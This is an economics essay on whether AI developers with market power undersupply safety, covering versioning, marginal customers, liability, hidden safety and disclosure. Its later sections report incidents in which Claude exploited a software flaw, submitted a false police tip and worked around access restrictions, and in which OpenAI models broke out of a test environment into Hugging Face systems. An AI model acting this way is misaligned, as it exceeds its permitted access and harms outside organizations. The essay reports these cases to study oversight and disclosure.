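Running costs can exceed development costs without making it efficient to give some buyers a reduced version. If each unit of quality in the worked example also costs 50 cents to run for each buyer, the efficient quality drops to 0.63. Running the model then costs $0.31 million in total, compared with $0.20 million to develop it. Everyone should still get the full quality, because even the least keen buyer values the last unit at 63 cents, more than the 50 cents it costs to run.

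If running costs were $1 per unit, the efficient best version would have a quality of 0.35, and buyers below type 0.16 should get something weaker, down to 0.25 for the lowest type. A monopolist would still set quality too low in both its best version and its weaker ones. Its best version would have a quality of only 0.25, and the lower half of the market would get less than that, down to 0.06 for the lowest type.

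A smaller model or a shorter chain of reasoning saves computing power, so a cheap, weak version may be the efficient choice for some customers. Switching off a feature that costs almost nothing to provide is harder to justify as efficient. McAfee studies products whose two versions cost the same to supply because a competitive market would sell only the better one. A seller that offers both must therefore be doing it to charge customers different prices.

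### Safety in the model and safety at the point of access

Some safety comes from training, as when a developer teaches a model to check with the user before deleting files. Every copy of the model has this training. The developer adds other safeguards at the point of access, such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a setting that cuts off web access, and can apply them to some customers and not others.

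Trained-in safety fits Dall'Ara and Sartori's cost assumption well, because the developer pays for it once and every buyer gets it. If buyers can see and value this safety, the developer should keep adding to it until the cost of another unit equals the combined benefit to all buyers. A monopolist would stop earlier, because it can charge for only part of that benefit. The shortfall then affects every customer, as in Tsoy's model, not only those on cheaper plans.

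Bergemann and colleagues note that fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, the numbers set during training. A customer who fine-tunes a model may therefore undo some of the safety that the developer trained into it.

The result for safeguards at the point of access depends on whether buyers want them. Buyers would want a check that catches the model's own mistakes, but a monopolist might leave it out of cheaper plans, as in Mussa and Rosen's model, even if including it would cost almost nothing. A rule requiring the same checks on every plan would work like the ban on reduced versions, which in the worked example raised the quality sold to the least keen buyer from 0.25 to 0.63 and lowered that of the best version by only 0.02. The case for such a rule is weaker if the check is expensive to run, as when a second model has to review every answer.

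Safeguards against misuse reverse the order of the versions, because a security firm sees the model with safeguards as the reduced one. Giving every buyer the full product, without safeguards, is therefore no longer clearly efficient.

Harm to outsiders affects the efficient plan in the same way as a running cost, except that the developer does not pay it. Suppose copies are free to run, but each unit of capability in each buyer's hands does $1 of damage to other people. The best version in the efficient plan has a quality of 0.35, as it did when running costs were $1. But the monopolist ignores the damage and still develops a version with a quality of 0.65, almost twice the efficient level.

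## The case that marginal customers decide how much safety is supplied

A developer cannot give a bank more trained-in safety than a hobbyist, because both use copies of the same AI model. Spence's monopoly model fits that situation better than one in which the seller offers a menu of versions. In Spence's model, a monopolist sells one version to everybody at one price, and everybody can see how good it is. The monopolist chooses the quality that suits the marginal buyer, so quality may be too low or too high, depending on how that buyer differs from the other customers.

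Sheshinski (1976) analyzed the same problem a year after Spence, in *Price, Quality and Quantity Regulation in Monopoly Situations*. Sheshinski lists the safety of travel, along with its speed and frequency, among the qualities that a transport company chooses and pays for.

### Spence's condition

Buyers are ordered from the keenest to the least keen. The inverse demand P(x, q) is the most that the buyer in position x will pay for a product of quality q, which is also the highest price at which the seller can sell x copies. P_q(x, q) is the extra amount this buyer would pay for one more small unit of quality.

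If the seller raises quality by that unit and wants to keep selling x copies, it can raise the price by P_q(x, q). Any more would lose the marginal buyer. It collects the increase on all x copies, so it stops improving the product where

x · P_q(x, q) = marginal cost of quality.

A planner who wanted the largest total surplus would add up what the improvement is worth to every buyer served:

∫ P_q(t, q) dt, from 0 to x, = marginal cost of quality.

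Dividing both equations by x shows that the seller compares an improvement's cost per copy with what the marginal buyer would pay for it, while the planner compares that cost with what the average buyer would pay. At a given level of sales, the seller therefore sets quality too low if the average buyer values an improvement more than the marginal buyer does, and too high if the average buyer values it less. If all buyers value the improvement equally, the seller chooses the same quality as the planner.

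Suppose x is the number of buyers in millions, q is the level of safety, and a copy with safety q costs q² dollars to supply. The marginal cost of safety is then 2q dollars per copy. Sales are fixed for now at half a million copies.

In the first market, P = (1 + q)(1 − x). The buyer in position t would pay 1 − t dollars for another unit of safety, so the buyers who value the product most also value safety most. The marginal buyer would pay 50 cents for that unit and the average buyer 75 cents. The seller supplies a safety level of 0.25, but the best level for these customers is 0.375.

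In the second market, P = 1 − x + xq. The buyer in position t would pay t dollars for another unit of safety, so the keenest buyer would pay nothing, the marginal buyer 50 cents, and the average buyer 25 cents. The seller again supplies 0.25, which is now twice the best level of 0.125.

Amir and colleagues restate Spence's result that a seller always supplies too little quality if the price is fixed instead of the level of sales. The seller raises quality until the profit from attracting a few more customers just covers the cost of another small improvement. Existing customers would also gain from that improvement but would pay nothing extra for it, so the seller ignores their gain. A developer that keeps a subscription at the same price for years while changing the model behind it is in roughly this position.

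### When the seller also chooses how much to sell

A monopolist normally sells fewer copies than is efficient, which makes the comparison harder. Ellison, in *Monopoly*, a set of MIT lecture slides, notes that these lower sales often offset the first error. In the first market, a seller that cuts sales drops the buyers who care least about safety, so its marginal buyer cares about safety fairly strongly. The planner would serve many of the dropped buyers, and including them would lower the average concern for safety.

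In both examples the two effects cancel exactly.

| | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Safety at sales of 0.5 million: seller | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Safety at sales of 0.5 million: planner | 0.375 | 0.125 |
| Safety when sales can vary: seller | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Safety when sales can vary: planner | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| Sales chosen by the seller (millions) | 0.47 | 0.67 |
| Sales chosen by the planner (millions) | 0.94 | 1.33 |

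Lambertini (1998), in *Does Monopoly Undersupply Product Quality?*, traces this result to a footnote in Spence's paper. The monopolist chooses the efficient quality when inverse demand is linear in output, meaning that each extra copy sold lowers the price by the same amount. The monopolist then sells half as many copies as the planner would, and its marginal buyer is the planner's average buyer.

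The monopolist can still supply too little safety for the customers it serves. In the first market, its 0.47 million customers would on average pay 76 cents for another unit of safety, and the best level for them is 0.38, well above the 0.26 they get. A level of 0.26 is right only for the larger market that an efficient price would create. A regulator that can require more safety but cannot lower prices should therefore require more than 0.26.

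With other demand curves, the effects may not cancel. In Lambertini's account, where keener buyers also value quality more, the monopolist supplies too little quality if its sales are close to the efficient level, and may supply too much if its sales are far below it. A chatbot that reaches most of the people who would benefit from it is closer to the first case, while a coding agent priced for a few large firms is closer to the second.

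A monopolist that charges less than a planner would may also supply too little quality. When keener buyers value quality more, Sheshinski could rule out only one outcome, in which the monopolist sells a better product than the planner would at a lower price. Amir and colleagues construct a case in which the monopolist charges 2 for a quality of 1, while the planner would charge 9 for a quality of 3.

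They also correct one of Spence's propositions, which says when quality is too low or too high if the price sensitivity of demand depends only on quality. The proposition holds only if the monopolist chooses less than the best quality technically possible. If a safeguard is so cheap that the monopolist and the planner would both adopt the best version available, there is no distortion.

### Dangerous products

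Hua and Spier (2019), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, apply Spence's reasoning to products that can injure the people who buy them. In their main model, buyers see how safe the product is but differ in how exposed they are to accidents, and the seller cannot tell which buyers are more exposed. For a table saw, exposure could be how often the buyer uses it.

A buyer with exposure k gets a benefit of b₀ + bk from the product and has an accident with probability πk, which costs the buyer L dollars. The seller chooses π, and a lower π makes the product safer but more expensive to make. The basic benefit b₀ is large enough that the seller serves everyone.

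Which buyer is marginal depends on whether heavier use is worth the extra risk. If the benefit from each unit of exposure, b, is greater than the expected loss, πL, the heaviest users gain most and the lightest user is marginal. That user has few accidents and will pay little to avoid them, so the seller makes the product too dangerous. If b is less than πL, the heaviest user is marginal and the seller makes the product safer than is efficient.

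In one case of their numerical example, with the dollar amounts scaled up, exposure is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, an accident costs the buyer $100, and each unit costs 25π + 25/π dollars to make. The efficient π is 0.50, but the seller chooses 0.58 if b is $80 and 0.45 if b is $30.

Contracts can correct the second error. With b at $30, the seller would offer to pay $40 toward each accident and make the product slightly less safe, raising π from 0.45 to the efficient 0.50. A buyer's remaining expected loss would then be $30 per unit of exposure, which cancels the $30 benefit. Every buyer would value the product equally, so the seller could charge each of them that full value. Because the seller would keep the whole gain from trade, it would choose the efficient level of safety.

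With b at $80, the seller would offer no compensation. Most of the payments would go to heavy users, who already value the product at more than its price, and the seller wants to charge them more. It therefore disclaims liability and keeps the product too dangerous. A law requiring it to pay the full $100 per accident would bring π back to 0.50, because the seller would then bear all its customers' losses.

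So a private contract corrects excessive safety but not insufficient safety. Hua and Spier find that the case for liability still holds if the seller can offer many versions. Without legal intervention, the seller disclaims liability on all of them and underinvests in safety for every buyer except the most exposed, much as in Mussa and Rosen's model. They reach a similar conclusion when buyers cannot see how safe the product is before they buy it.

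Full compensation is no longer ideal when the price already keeps some people from buying, because the extra liability reduces sales further. In one simulation, the best legal rule makes the seller pay about a fifth of the loss, and in another, nothing.

Hua and Spier mention heavy users of Facebook and Amazon, who benefit more than light users but are also more likely to suffer from a data leak. Similarly, a company that runs a coding agent all day gains more from it than an occasional user does, but has more chances to lose files. If the gains outweigh the expected losses, which seems likely for most companies that keep using such agents, the model predicts that the developer will supply too little reliability and disclaim liability for the damage in its contract.

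Such disclaimers in AI contracts would not prove that developers have market power. Hua and Spier cite work by Choi and Spier in which competing firms also offer too little compensation, because each hopes to attract customers who rarely have accidents. Liability law may also help businesses less than consumers, because American courts, as Hua and Spier note, have been less willing to intervene when one company sells to another.

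### Which AI customers are marginal

At least three kinds of AI customer could plausibly be marginal, and they lead to different predictions.

A casual user who asks a chatbot for a recipe twice a week loses little from a wrong answer and gains little from a stronger model. If people like this are the marginal customers, the developer supplies less reliability and less capability than its average customer would pay for.

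A cost-conscious firm may be marginal even if AI is worth a great deal to it, because it could use a cheaper open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download). It pays the developer only for what the cheaper model lacks. If that is mostly capability, the firm may value further capability more than the average customer does, and the developer would then supply too much of it. The firm might also value reliability highly if its agents work unattended, but it would have little reason to pay for safeguards against misuse.

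Telephone companies faced a similar mix of customers. In *The measurement and encouragement of telephone service quality*, Berg and Lynch (1992) contrast a faster dial tone with a clearer signal. Existing subscribers liked a faster dial tone, but it probably attracted few new ones, so a monopolist would tend to supply too little of it. Signal clarity mattered more to business users, who could build their own networks if noise interfered with their data. The threat of losing them gave the company a stronger reason to improve clarity. Two kinds of AI safety could differ in the same way. Existing users might appreciate an agent that asks before deleting a file, while a bank's decision to sign up might depend on better data security.

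Hospitals and banks are marginal customers if they want to use AI but doubt that it is safe enough. The developer would then supply more reliability than its average customer would pay for. It might also supply too little capability, since a hospital that wants accurate summaries of patient notes gains little from a model that is better at programming. Anthropic's work on safeguards with finance and healthcare companies is consistent with such customers being marginal, but a developer might do the same to please large customers who weren't considering leaving.

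More safety than the average customer would pay for is not necessarily too much for society, because the model's errors may also harm people who never bought it, such as a hospital's patients or a bank's depositors.

A developer probably has some marginal customers in every group it serves. If it sells one model at one price, each group influences how much safety it supplies in proportion to the number of the group's members who would leave over a small price rise. Suppose a developer has 900,000 casual users, who would each pay $1 for a safety improvement, and 100,000 institutions, which would each pay $9. Customers would pay $1.80 on average.

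Now suppose a small price rise would drive away 30,000 casual users and 10,000 institutions. These marginal customers value safety at $3 on average, so the developer supplies too much of it for its customers as a whole. If the institutions find it hard to switch, the same price rise might drive away 39,000 casual users and only 1,000 institutions. The average among marginal customers then falls to $1.20, and the developer supplies too little safety, even though no customer values it any differently.

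Counting a developer's customers or its revenue by industry therefore cannot show whether it supplies too much or too little safety. Useful evidence would show which customers leave when prices change and what they would have paid for safety. Where a developer charges by the token, even a bank that would remain a customer at a higher price has marginal uses, such as a routine task it would stop automating if the price rose. Safety may matter less in those tasks than in the bank's more important ones, which would push the developer toward supplying too little.

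### What the price leaves out

Spence's regulator has to find out what safety is worth to the average buyer, and the two worked markets show why sales data may not help. At sales of half a million, the price is (1 + q)/2 dollars in both markets, so a regulator who watched the seller try different levels of safety at that level of sales would see identical prices. Yet the seller supplies less safety than customers need in one market and more than they need in the other.

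Sibly (2003), in *Quality, Monopoly and Efficiency*, objects that in practice nobody observes the value that customers who would buy anyway place on quality. Sibly adds that some of this value may not affect demand at all. A household may be glad its water pressure is high enough to fight a fire, but use no more water because of it. Similarly, a company might value a dependable way to shut down a misbehaving agent without giving the agent any more work. For preferences like these, Sibly finds that the monopolist supplies less than the efficient quality under two common assumptions about costs.

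Utility regulators try to fill the gap by asking customers. The Regulation Body of Knowledge's *Quality of Service*, a guide for regulators, recommends setting quality by its marginal benefit to the average customer. Because this benefit is hard to determine, the guide lists surveys, complaints, comparisons between companies and optional levels of service as ways to learn about it. NERA and ACNielsen's *Willingness to Pay Research Study* surveyed customers for two Australian utilities, ACTEW and ActewAGL, and found that they would pay for both fewer and shorter interruptions.

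A survey could ask AI customers what they would pay to halve the rate at which an agent destroys data. Their answers would probably be less reliable than those of utility customers, because most utility customers have experienced a power cut. Anthropic's prices do not provide an estimate either, because the company charges the same for its models with and without certain safeguards. Even if the prices differed, the difference would mostly reflect the preferences of customers undecided between the two versions.

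Spence suggested that rate-of-return regulation might have advantages when a monopolist chooses quality. This regulation limits a company's profit to a percentage of the capital it has invested. The company can then earn more in total by investing more, so it tends to use more capital than it otherwise would. Berg and Lynch explain that if quality requires a lot of capital and the monopolist was supplying too little quality, both quality and output rise. The regulator needs the company's accounts but does not have to measure what the average customer would pay.

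The same rule can make matters worse if quality depends mainly on labor. In *Regulation and Product Quality in a Multiproduct Firm*, Besanko, Donnenfeld and White (1988) find that when a seller offers two versions, the rule raises the quality of both if the better version is the capital-intensive one, and lowers the quality of both if the cheaper version is the capital-intensive one. In *Rate of Return Regulation and Product Variety*, Besanko (1988) finds that under plausible assumptions about technology, every buyer gets higher quality, and some get more than is efficient. Consumers gain overall, and society also gains if the permitted return is close to what the monopolist would have earned without regulation.

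For a frontier developer, capability depends heavily on capital such as chips and data centers. Safety needs both computing power and people to test models and investigate failures. Rate-of-return regulation would therefore probably raise capability more than safety, and could shift spending away from the safety work that depends most on staff.

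## The case that safety is undersupplied because buyers cannot see it

In Spence's model, as in Mussa and Rosen's, customers know how good the product is before they buy it, but AI customers often cannot judge safety in advance. The bank, for example, could not tell which of two versions made fewer dangerous mistakes. A developer may therefore be unable to charge more for a safer model.

### What hidden safety costs

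This hypothetical example does not come from any published model. Suppose every user would pay $2 for a perfectly safe AI agent. An agent with safety s costs the developer s²/2 dollars per user to supply. It causes its user an expected 1 − s dollars of harm and harms nobody else. The developer has to pay a share α of any harm, and the user bears the rest.

If users can see s, they subtract the harm they expect to bear from what they will pay. The developer's profit per user is then

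2 − (1 − α)(1 − s) − α(1 − s) − s²/2 = 2 − (1 − s) − s²/2.

The share α does not affect the developer's choice of safety, because the developer bears all the harm, partly as compensation and partly as a lower price. The developer raises safety to the efficient level of 1, where another unit would cost $1 and prevent $1 of harm.

If users cannot see s, the price depends on the safety they expect, and the developer cannot change their expectations by making the agent safer. Another unit of safety saves the developer only α dollars in compensation, so it chooses s = α. The table shows the results for α = 0.4.

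| | Visible safety | Hidden safety, users anticipate it | Hidden safety, users unaware of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Price | $2.00 | $1.64 | $2.00 |
| Developer's profit per user | $1.50 | $1.32 | $1.68 |
| User's surplus | $0 | $0 | −$0.36 |
| Total surplus per user | $1.50 | $1.32 | $1.32 |

Users who work out that the developer will choose a safety level of 0.4 will pay only $1.64. The developer is therefore worse off because it can't prove its safety to users. It would pay up to 18 cents per user for a credible audit, because it could then raise safety to 1 and charge $2.

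An audit is worth nothing to a developer whose users are unaware of the risk, since they already pay $2. If the audit made them aware of it, the developer's best response would be to raise safety to 1, but its profit would still fall from $1.68 to $1.50, so it would refuse even a free audit.

Market power does not contribute to this shortfall. A competitive developer would also choose a safety level of α, because its price depends on what users expect. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2016) surveys the standard model of product liability, in which harm rises in proportion to use. In this model, a monopolist and competitive firms all choose the efficient level of safety when buyers can see it, whether or not the law makes them pay for harm. A firm spends nothing on safety if buyers cannot see it and the firm pays for none of the harm.

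Making the developer pay for all the harm (α = 1) would solve the problem in the example, even if users still could not see how safe the product was. Damages may need to be even higher when a firm invests in safety once, as in training. In a model by Baumann and Friehe that Daughety and Reinganum describe, the best rule makes each firm pay 1 + 1/(n + 1) times the harm, where n is the number of firms, so a monopolist would pay one and a half times the harm.

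### Buyers who underestimate the harm

Most AI users probably fall between the two extremes in the table, knowing that there is a risk but underestimating it. In *Products Liability, Consumer Misperceptions, and Market Power*, Polinsky and Rogerson (1982) compare liability rules for buyers like these. Strict liability makes the seller pay for all harm, however careful it was. This rule leads to the right level of safety whatever the seller's market power, but a seller with market power still sells too little.

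Under a negligence rule, the seller pays for harm only if it took less care than the law requires. It therefore takes the required care, and buyers bear the remaining harm. Because they underestimate that harm, they buy more than they would under strict liability, which partly corrects the monopolist's low sales.

Suppose the most that buyers will pay starts at $6 and falls by $1 for every million copies sold. A copy made with due care costs $1 to supply and causes $1 of expected harm, which buyers ignore. Efficient sales are 4 million. A monopolist would sell 2 million under strict liability and 2.5 million under negligence, so switching from strict liability to negligence would raise total surplus from $6 million to about $6.9 million. Polinsky and Rogerson find that if market power is great enough, no liability may be better still, even though the product becomes less safe.

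This is a weak argument for treating AI developers leniently. It depends on high prices keeping out many people who would benefit, but several developers offer a chatbot for free. It also depends on additional sales being a gain, which they may not be if the product harms outsiders.

### Buyers who can tell, and buyers who remember

Cooper and Ross (1985), in *Monopoly provision of product quality with uninformed buyers*, study the case where only some of a monopolist's customers can judge quality before buying. They find that if all the customers have the same taste for quality, the monopolist will not try to take advantage of the uninformed ones.

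A developer can profit from undersupplying safety when few users can test for it. Suppose the developer of the hypothetical agent charges $2, and some users can test the agent's safety while the rest trust that its safety level is 1. If the developer cuts safety to 0.4, it gains 18 cents on each trusting user but loses every user who can test, along with $1.50 of profit on each. The cut is profitable only if fewer than about 11% of users can test.

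Banks and security firms that test models before buying could protect casual users in the same way, but only if everyone gets the same version and the two groups worry about the same failures. A bank's tests might show that an agent loses files but not that a chatbot gives bad advice to a distressed teenager.

Cooper and Ross find that a monopolist may gain by letting quality vary at random when buyers' tastes differ. Suppose a bank dislikes uncertainty more than a hobbyist does. An erratic cheap version would put off the bank more than the hobbyist, so the developer could charge the bank more for a dependable version. Whether this is profitable depends on how much each group dislikes risk and how fast costs rise with quality.

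Buyers who cannot see how safe a product is may still learn from accidents. In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) argue that fear of losing sales often leads firms to make products safer even without liability. Daughety and Reinganum reply that this argument depends heavily on buyers being able to observe safety.

They also describe a model by Ganuza, Gomez and Robles in which reputation helps give a firm a reason to take care. Consumers cannot see safety, but they stop buying for a while after an accident, just long enough to make carelessness unprofitable. If the firm is also liable for the harm, a shorter boycott is enough.

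A boycott works only if consumers know whose product failed. In a model by Baniak and Grajzl, consumers know only the industry's average safety, so each firm's spending on safety improves its rivals' reputations as well as its own. Without liability, firms then supply too little safety. With AI, a customer whose files disappear knows which agent was running, but the victim of a fraudulent email will rarely know which model wrote it.

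### Why price may reveal nothing

A buyer who cannot see quality might try to infer it from the price. *Monopoly with Asymmetric Information about Quality* (Laffont and Maskin, 1987) models a monopolist that knows its product's quality but whose buyers do not. Buyers discover the quality after purchase, but no court can verify it, so a warranty is useless. Buyers also purchase too rarely for a reputation to form.

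A high price can persuade buyers that quality is high only if a seller with a worse product would not want to charge the same price. The price must therefore be so high that the seller loses most of its sales.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and a buyer who expects quality q at a price of p dollars buys q − p units. Each unit sold costs the seller nothing if quality is 1 and 50 cents if it is 2. A seller known to have the worse product would charge 50 cents and earn 25 cents per buyer. A seller with the better product would have to charge $1.87 to prove its quality, because at a slightly lower price a seller with the worse product would earn more by charging the same and passing its product off as the better one. At $1.87, the seller with the better product would sell 0.13 units and earn 18 cents per buyer.

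If both kinds of seller charge 87.5 cents instead, buyers can't infer quality from the price, so they expect a quality of 1.5. The seller with the better product then earns 23 cents, and the one with the worse product earns 55 cents. Even the better seller prefers not to reveal its quality through its price.

Laffont and Maskin prove that the seller earns its highest average profit by setting a price that reveals nothing about quality, whenever buyers' value for the product rises with quality at least as fast as the seller's own value (the 0 and 50 cents in the example). If the seller's own value rises much faster, the price can reveal quality without reducing the seller's profit. In Laffont and Maskin's own example, quality rises from 1 to 1.25 and the seller's value from 0 to 1, so a seller with the better product would want a high price and few sales anyway.

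The regulator in Laffont and Maskin's model cannot see quality either. When the seller prefers to reveal nothing, the best tax the regulator can design makes the seller supply the same quantity whatever the quality, and society loses some of the gains from trade.

The seller in this model cannot choose its product's quality, so the model cannot show that hidden safety leads to a less safe product. But in the model, a monopolist with a good product may not want to use price to prove that the product is good.

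### Secrecy and the price of openness

*Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) lets the firm affect safety as well as information. The firm sells a product over two periods. At first nobody, including the firm, knows how safe its technology is. Some customers are harmed and complain, and only the firm sees all the complaints, so only it learns the true level of safety. It then keeps the technology or pays for a new one, whose safety is again unknown.

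Before selling anything, the firm chooses whether its policy will be to settle confidentially with injured customers or to be open. A firm that chooses openness needs an outside monitor, because customers would not otherwise believe it.

Confidentiality lowers the average safety of products sold in the second period, partly because injured customers cannot share information and so fewer of them can prove their cases. The firm then pays settlements less often when its products cause harm, so it keeps some technology that it would have replaced without confidentiality.

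Confidentiality also makes customers wary of high prices, which reduces sales of the safest products. Suppose a harmless product is worth $120 to a customer, each injury costs the customer $60 and the firm $40, and a firm with perfectly safe technology could earn $50 by putting each unit of unsold capacity to another use. If the worst technology the firm would keep injures one customer in ten, the product made with it sells to everyone at $114. A product that injures nobody sells for $120, but only 91% of customers buy it. If everyone bought at that price, a firm with less safe technology would charge $120 too.

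Lower safety can be efficient in this model. If harm falls only on customers, confidentiality may save enough in legal costs to leave the firm better off and customers no worse off. If harm also falls on outsiders whom the firm does not fully compensate, the firm keeps too much unsafe technology with or without confidentiality.

The firm chooses openness if credible auditing is cheap enough. If secrecy doesn't weaken lawsuits, it only makes customers wary, so the firm would pay to end it. The more secrecy weakens lawsuits, the less the firm will pay for an audit, and it may refuse even a free one because openness would lead to more successful claims against it. Customers here fully understand the risk, whereas the hypothetical developer refused a free audit because its users were unaware of it.

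Daughety and Reinganum give a real example of a company paying to make its openness about prices credible. General Electric hired an accounting firm to verify that it was passing on later price cuts to earlier buyers of its turbine generators. But they observe that few if any firms commit to openness about product safety.

### Why silence is not always bad news

In a 1981 article on warranties and disclosure, the economist Sanford Grossman gave a version of the well-known argument that secrecy about quality should end on its own.

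Suppose four developers sell models with expected harms of $1, $2, $3 and $4 per user, and each can prove its figure at no cost. If all four stay silent, buyers expect $2.50 of harm from each. The safest developer can then raise its price by $1.50 by publishing its figure. Buyers now expect $3 of harm from the three silent developers, so the next safest publishes too. The third follows, and buyers correctly conclude that the last silent developer has the worst model.

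This argument holds only if proof is cheap. If it held in practice, buyers would always learn the truth and hidden safety would be a minor problem. But if an audit costs 60 cents per user, the third developer won't publish one, because doing so would raise its price by only 50 cents. Buyers then know that the two models without published audits are less safe than the others, but not which of the two is safer.

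Buyers must also notice when a developer discloses nothing and understand what that means. Users unaware of a risk do not wonder why a developer has published nothing about it. And disclosure must not harm the developer in other ways, such as helping injured customers win lawsuits or revealing methods to rivals.

Even attentive buyers may not know whether a developer has anything to disclose, because a developer that never ran a test looks the same from outside as one that ran it and withheld a bad result. Buyers also won't reward good news they don't care about, such as proof that a model is hard to misuse.

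### How much frontier developers disclose

AI companies have disclosed far less than Grossman's argument predicts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build their models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024.

Some of that drop reflects a harder test. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that the researchers added new indicators and made several others stricter. But companies also cooperated less. Only 30% of those contacted agreed to submit a report on their own practices, down from 74% the year before.

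The scores ranged from 14 for xAI and Midjourney to 95 for IBM, so a company can disclose far more than most do. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to earn a high one. A high rank would be worth more if customers took a company's failure to disclose as a bad sign. The three highest-scoring companies sell mainly to businesses, which may mean that professional buyers ask harder questions.

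The index is only a rough measure of hidden risk. Many of its indicators cover subjects such as training data and computing power, which a company might keep secret because of competition or copyright while being open about safety. Companies do tend to publish risk evaluations, but Wan and colleagues object that the companies often describe their methods in too little detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and that none adequately discloses how much its training data overlaps with the tests.

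Developers also publish bad news about themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies, which Anthropic notified. The company judged the real-world impact minimal. It left out names and some details, partly at the organizations' request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Those motives are reasonable, but the omissions make it harder for outsiders to check Anthropic's judgment.

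Fortune reported one such case in October 2026. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police, who had marked the tip as spam, called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable."

Outside audits could make a developer's statements more credible, depending on the audits' terms. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of an internal Anthropic report on the risk of models acting against their developer's intentions. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes state that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's report, though they expect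 different terms in future.

A veto over publication weakens an audit even if the developer never uses the veto. Readers of a favorable review cannot tell whether the developer would have blocked an unfavorable one. If they don't know that a review is under way, they won't notice if it is never published.

Auditors also depend on what a developer's staff are allowed to tell them. In October 2026 the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was part of the job. OpenAI says the dismissals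 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

The public accounts do not show who is right, or whether OpenAI was hiding any particular risk. But if staff believe they could lose their jobs for speaking to an evaluator, the evaluator will probably learn less, whatever the company intended. In their letter about the dismissals, the three researchers said they feared that staff were already becoming less willing to disagree openly.

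### What developers do not know either

A developer cannot disclose safety problems it has not found. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that Anthropic then began reviewing its own tests and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

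The review had missed a fourth case. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that it happened in January and that the company discovered it in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

For about seven months, then, neither Anthropic nor its customers knew about the January incident. Anthropic published the case on September 9, at most several weeks after learning of it. The period when neither knew was much longer than the period when only Anthropic did, but we can't infer much from this about how common each situation is, because outsiders can only study the incidents that a developer eventually discloses.

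Laffont and Maskin's model leaves out shared ignorance, since their seller always knows its quality. Daughety and Reinganum include it, but only until injured customers complain, and they assume that every injured customer does. That assumption fits poorly when AI agents act on other people's websites, since the Philadelphia police, for example, had no reason to connect a piece of spam with Anthropic.

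Anthropic already had the transcripts of the January incident but learned of the incident only after searching further. How much a developer knows about its models therefore depends partly on how much it spends looking for failures, and customers cannot see that spending any better than they can see safety. If a developer reasons like the hypothetical agent, it will search only as much as its own share of the harm justifies.

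A developer required to publish whatever it finds might search less, if the findings would damage its reputation or expose it to lawsuits. Disclosure can also lead rivals to search more, as when OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to start looking.

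## The case that capability is pushed too far because others bear the harm

Even if customers could see exactly how safe an AI model was, its price would not reflect harm to people who take no part in the sale. A developer that ignores this harm has a reason to supply too much capability, while its market power, as Mussa and Rosen argue, gives it a reason to supply too little. The size of the harm determines which effect is larger.

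### Adding harm to the worked example

In the earlier example of how market power keeps quality too low, buyers' types were spread evenly from 1 to 2, and a version with capability q cost q²/2 dollars. A competitive market gave a buyer of type θ a capability of θ, and a monopolist gave the same buyer 2θ − 2. If each unit of capability a buyer gets does h dollars of damage to outsiders, the efficient level falls to θ − h, but the monopolist still supplies 2θ − 2.

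The two levels match only at θ = 2 − h, where 2θ − 2 = θ − h. Buyers above that type get too much capability, and buyers below it get too little. If h is 50 cents, the dividing line is at θ = 1.5. The keenest buyer gets a capability of 2 when the efficient level is 1.5, and the least keen gets 0 when it is 0.5. Average capability is 1 under both plans, even though almost every buyer gets an inefficient level.

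Net surplus is what buyers gain from the product minus the cost of supplying it and the damage to outsiders. Without harm, it averages $1 per buyer under monopoly and 7/6 dollars under competition. The monopolist supplies an average capability of 1 and the competitive market 1.5, so harm of h dollars per unit of capability reduces these amounts to 1 − h and 7/6 − 1.5h. Monopoly yields more net surplus than competition once h exceeds 1/3.

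| Harm per unit of capability | Efficient plan | Monopoly | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.17 | $1.00 | $1.17 |
| $0.33 | $0.72 | $0.67 | $0.67 |
| $0.50 | $0.54 | $0.50 | $0.42 |
| $1.00 | $0.17 | $0 | −$0.33 |

When h is $1, the monopolist gives every buyer above the lowest type twice the efficient capability, and the damage to others equals the combined gain to buyers and the seller.

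For AI, h should be the harm to outsiders minus any benefit to them. When defenders use a model to repair widely used software, for example, they protect millions of people who pay the developer nothing. If the benefit were larger than the harm, h would be negative, and every buyer would get too little capability.

### Why the offset is luck

The two errors can cancel because they have opposite signs. *Environmental Policy in General Equilibrium under Market Power and Price Discrimination* (2025), a study of energy markets, splits the change in welfare into two terms. The first is the change in output times the gap between price and marginal cost. The second is the change in pollution times the gap between the pollution tax and the damage. If a firm with market power cuts its output and pays no pollution tax, the first term is a loss and the second is a gain.

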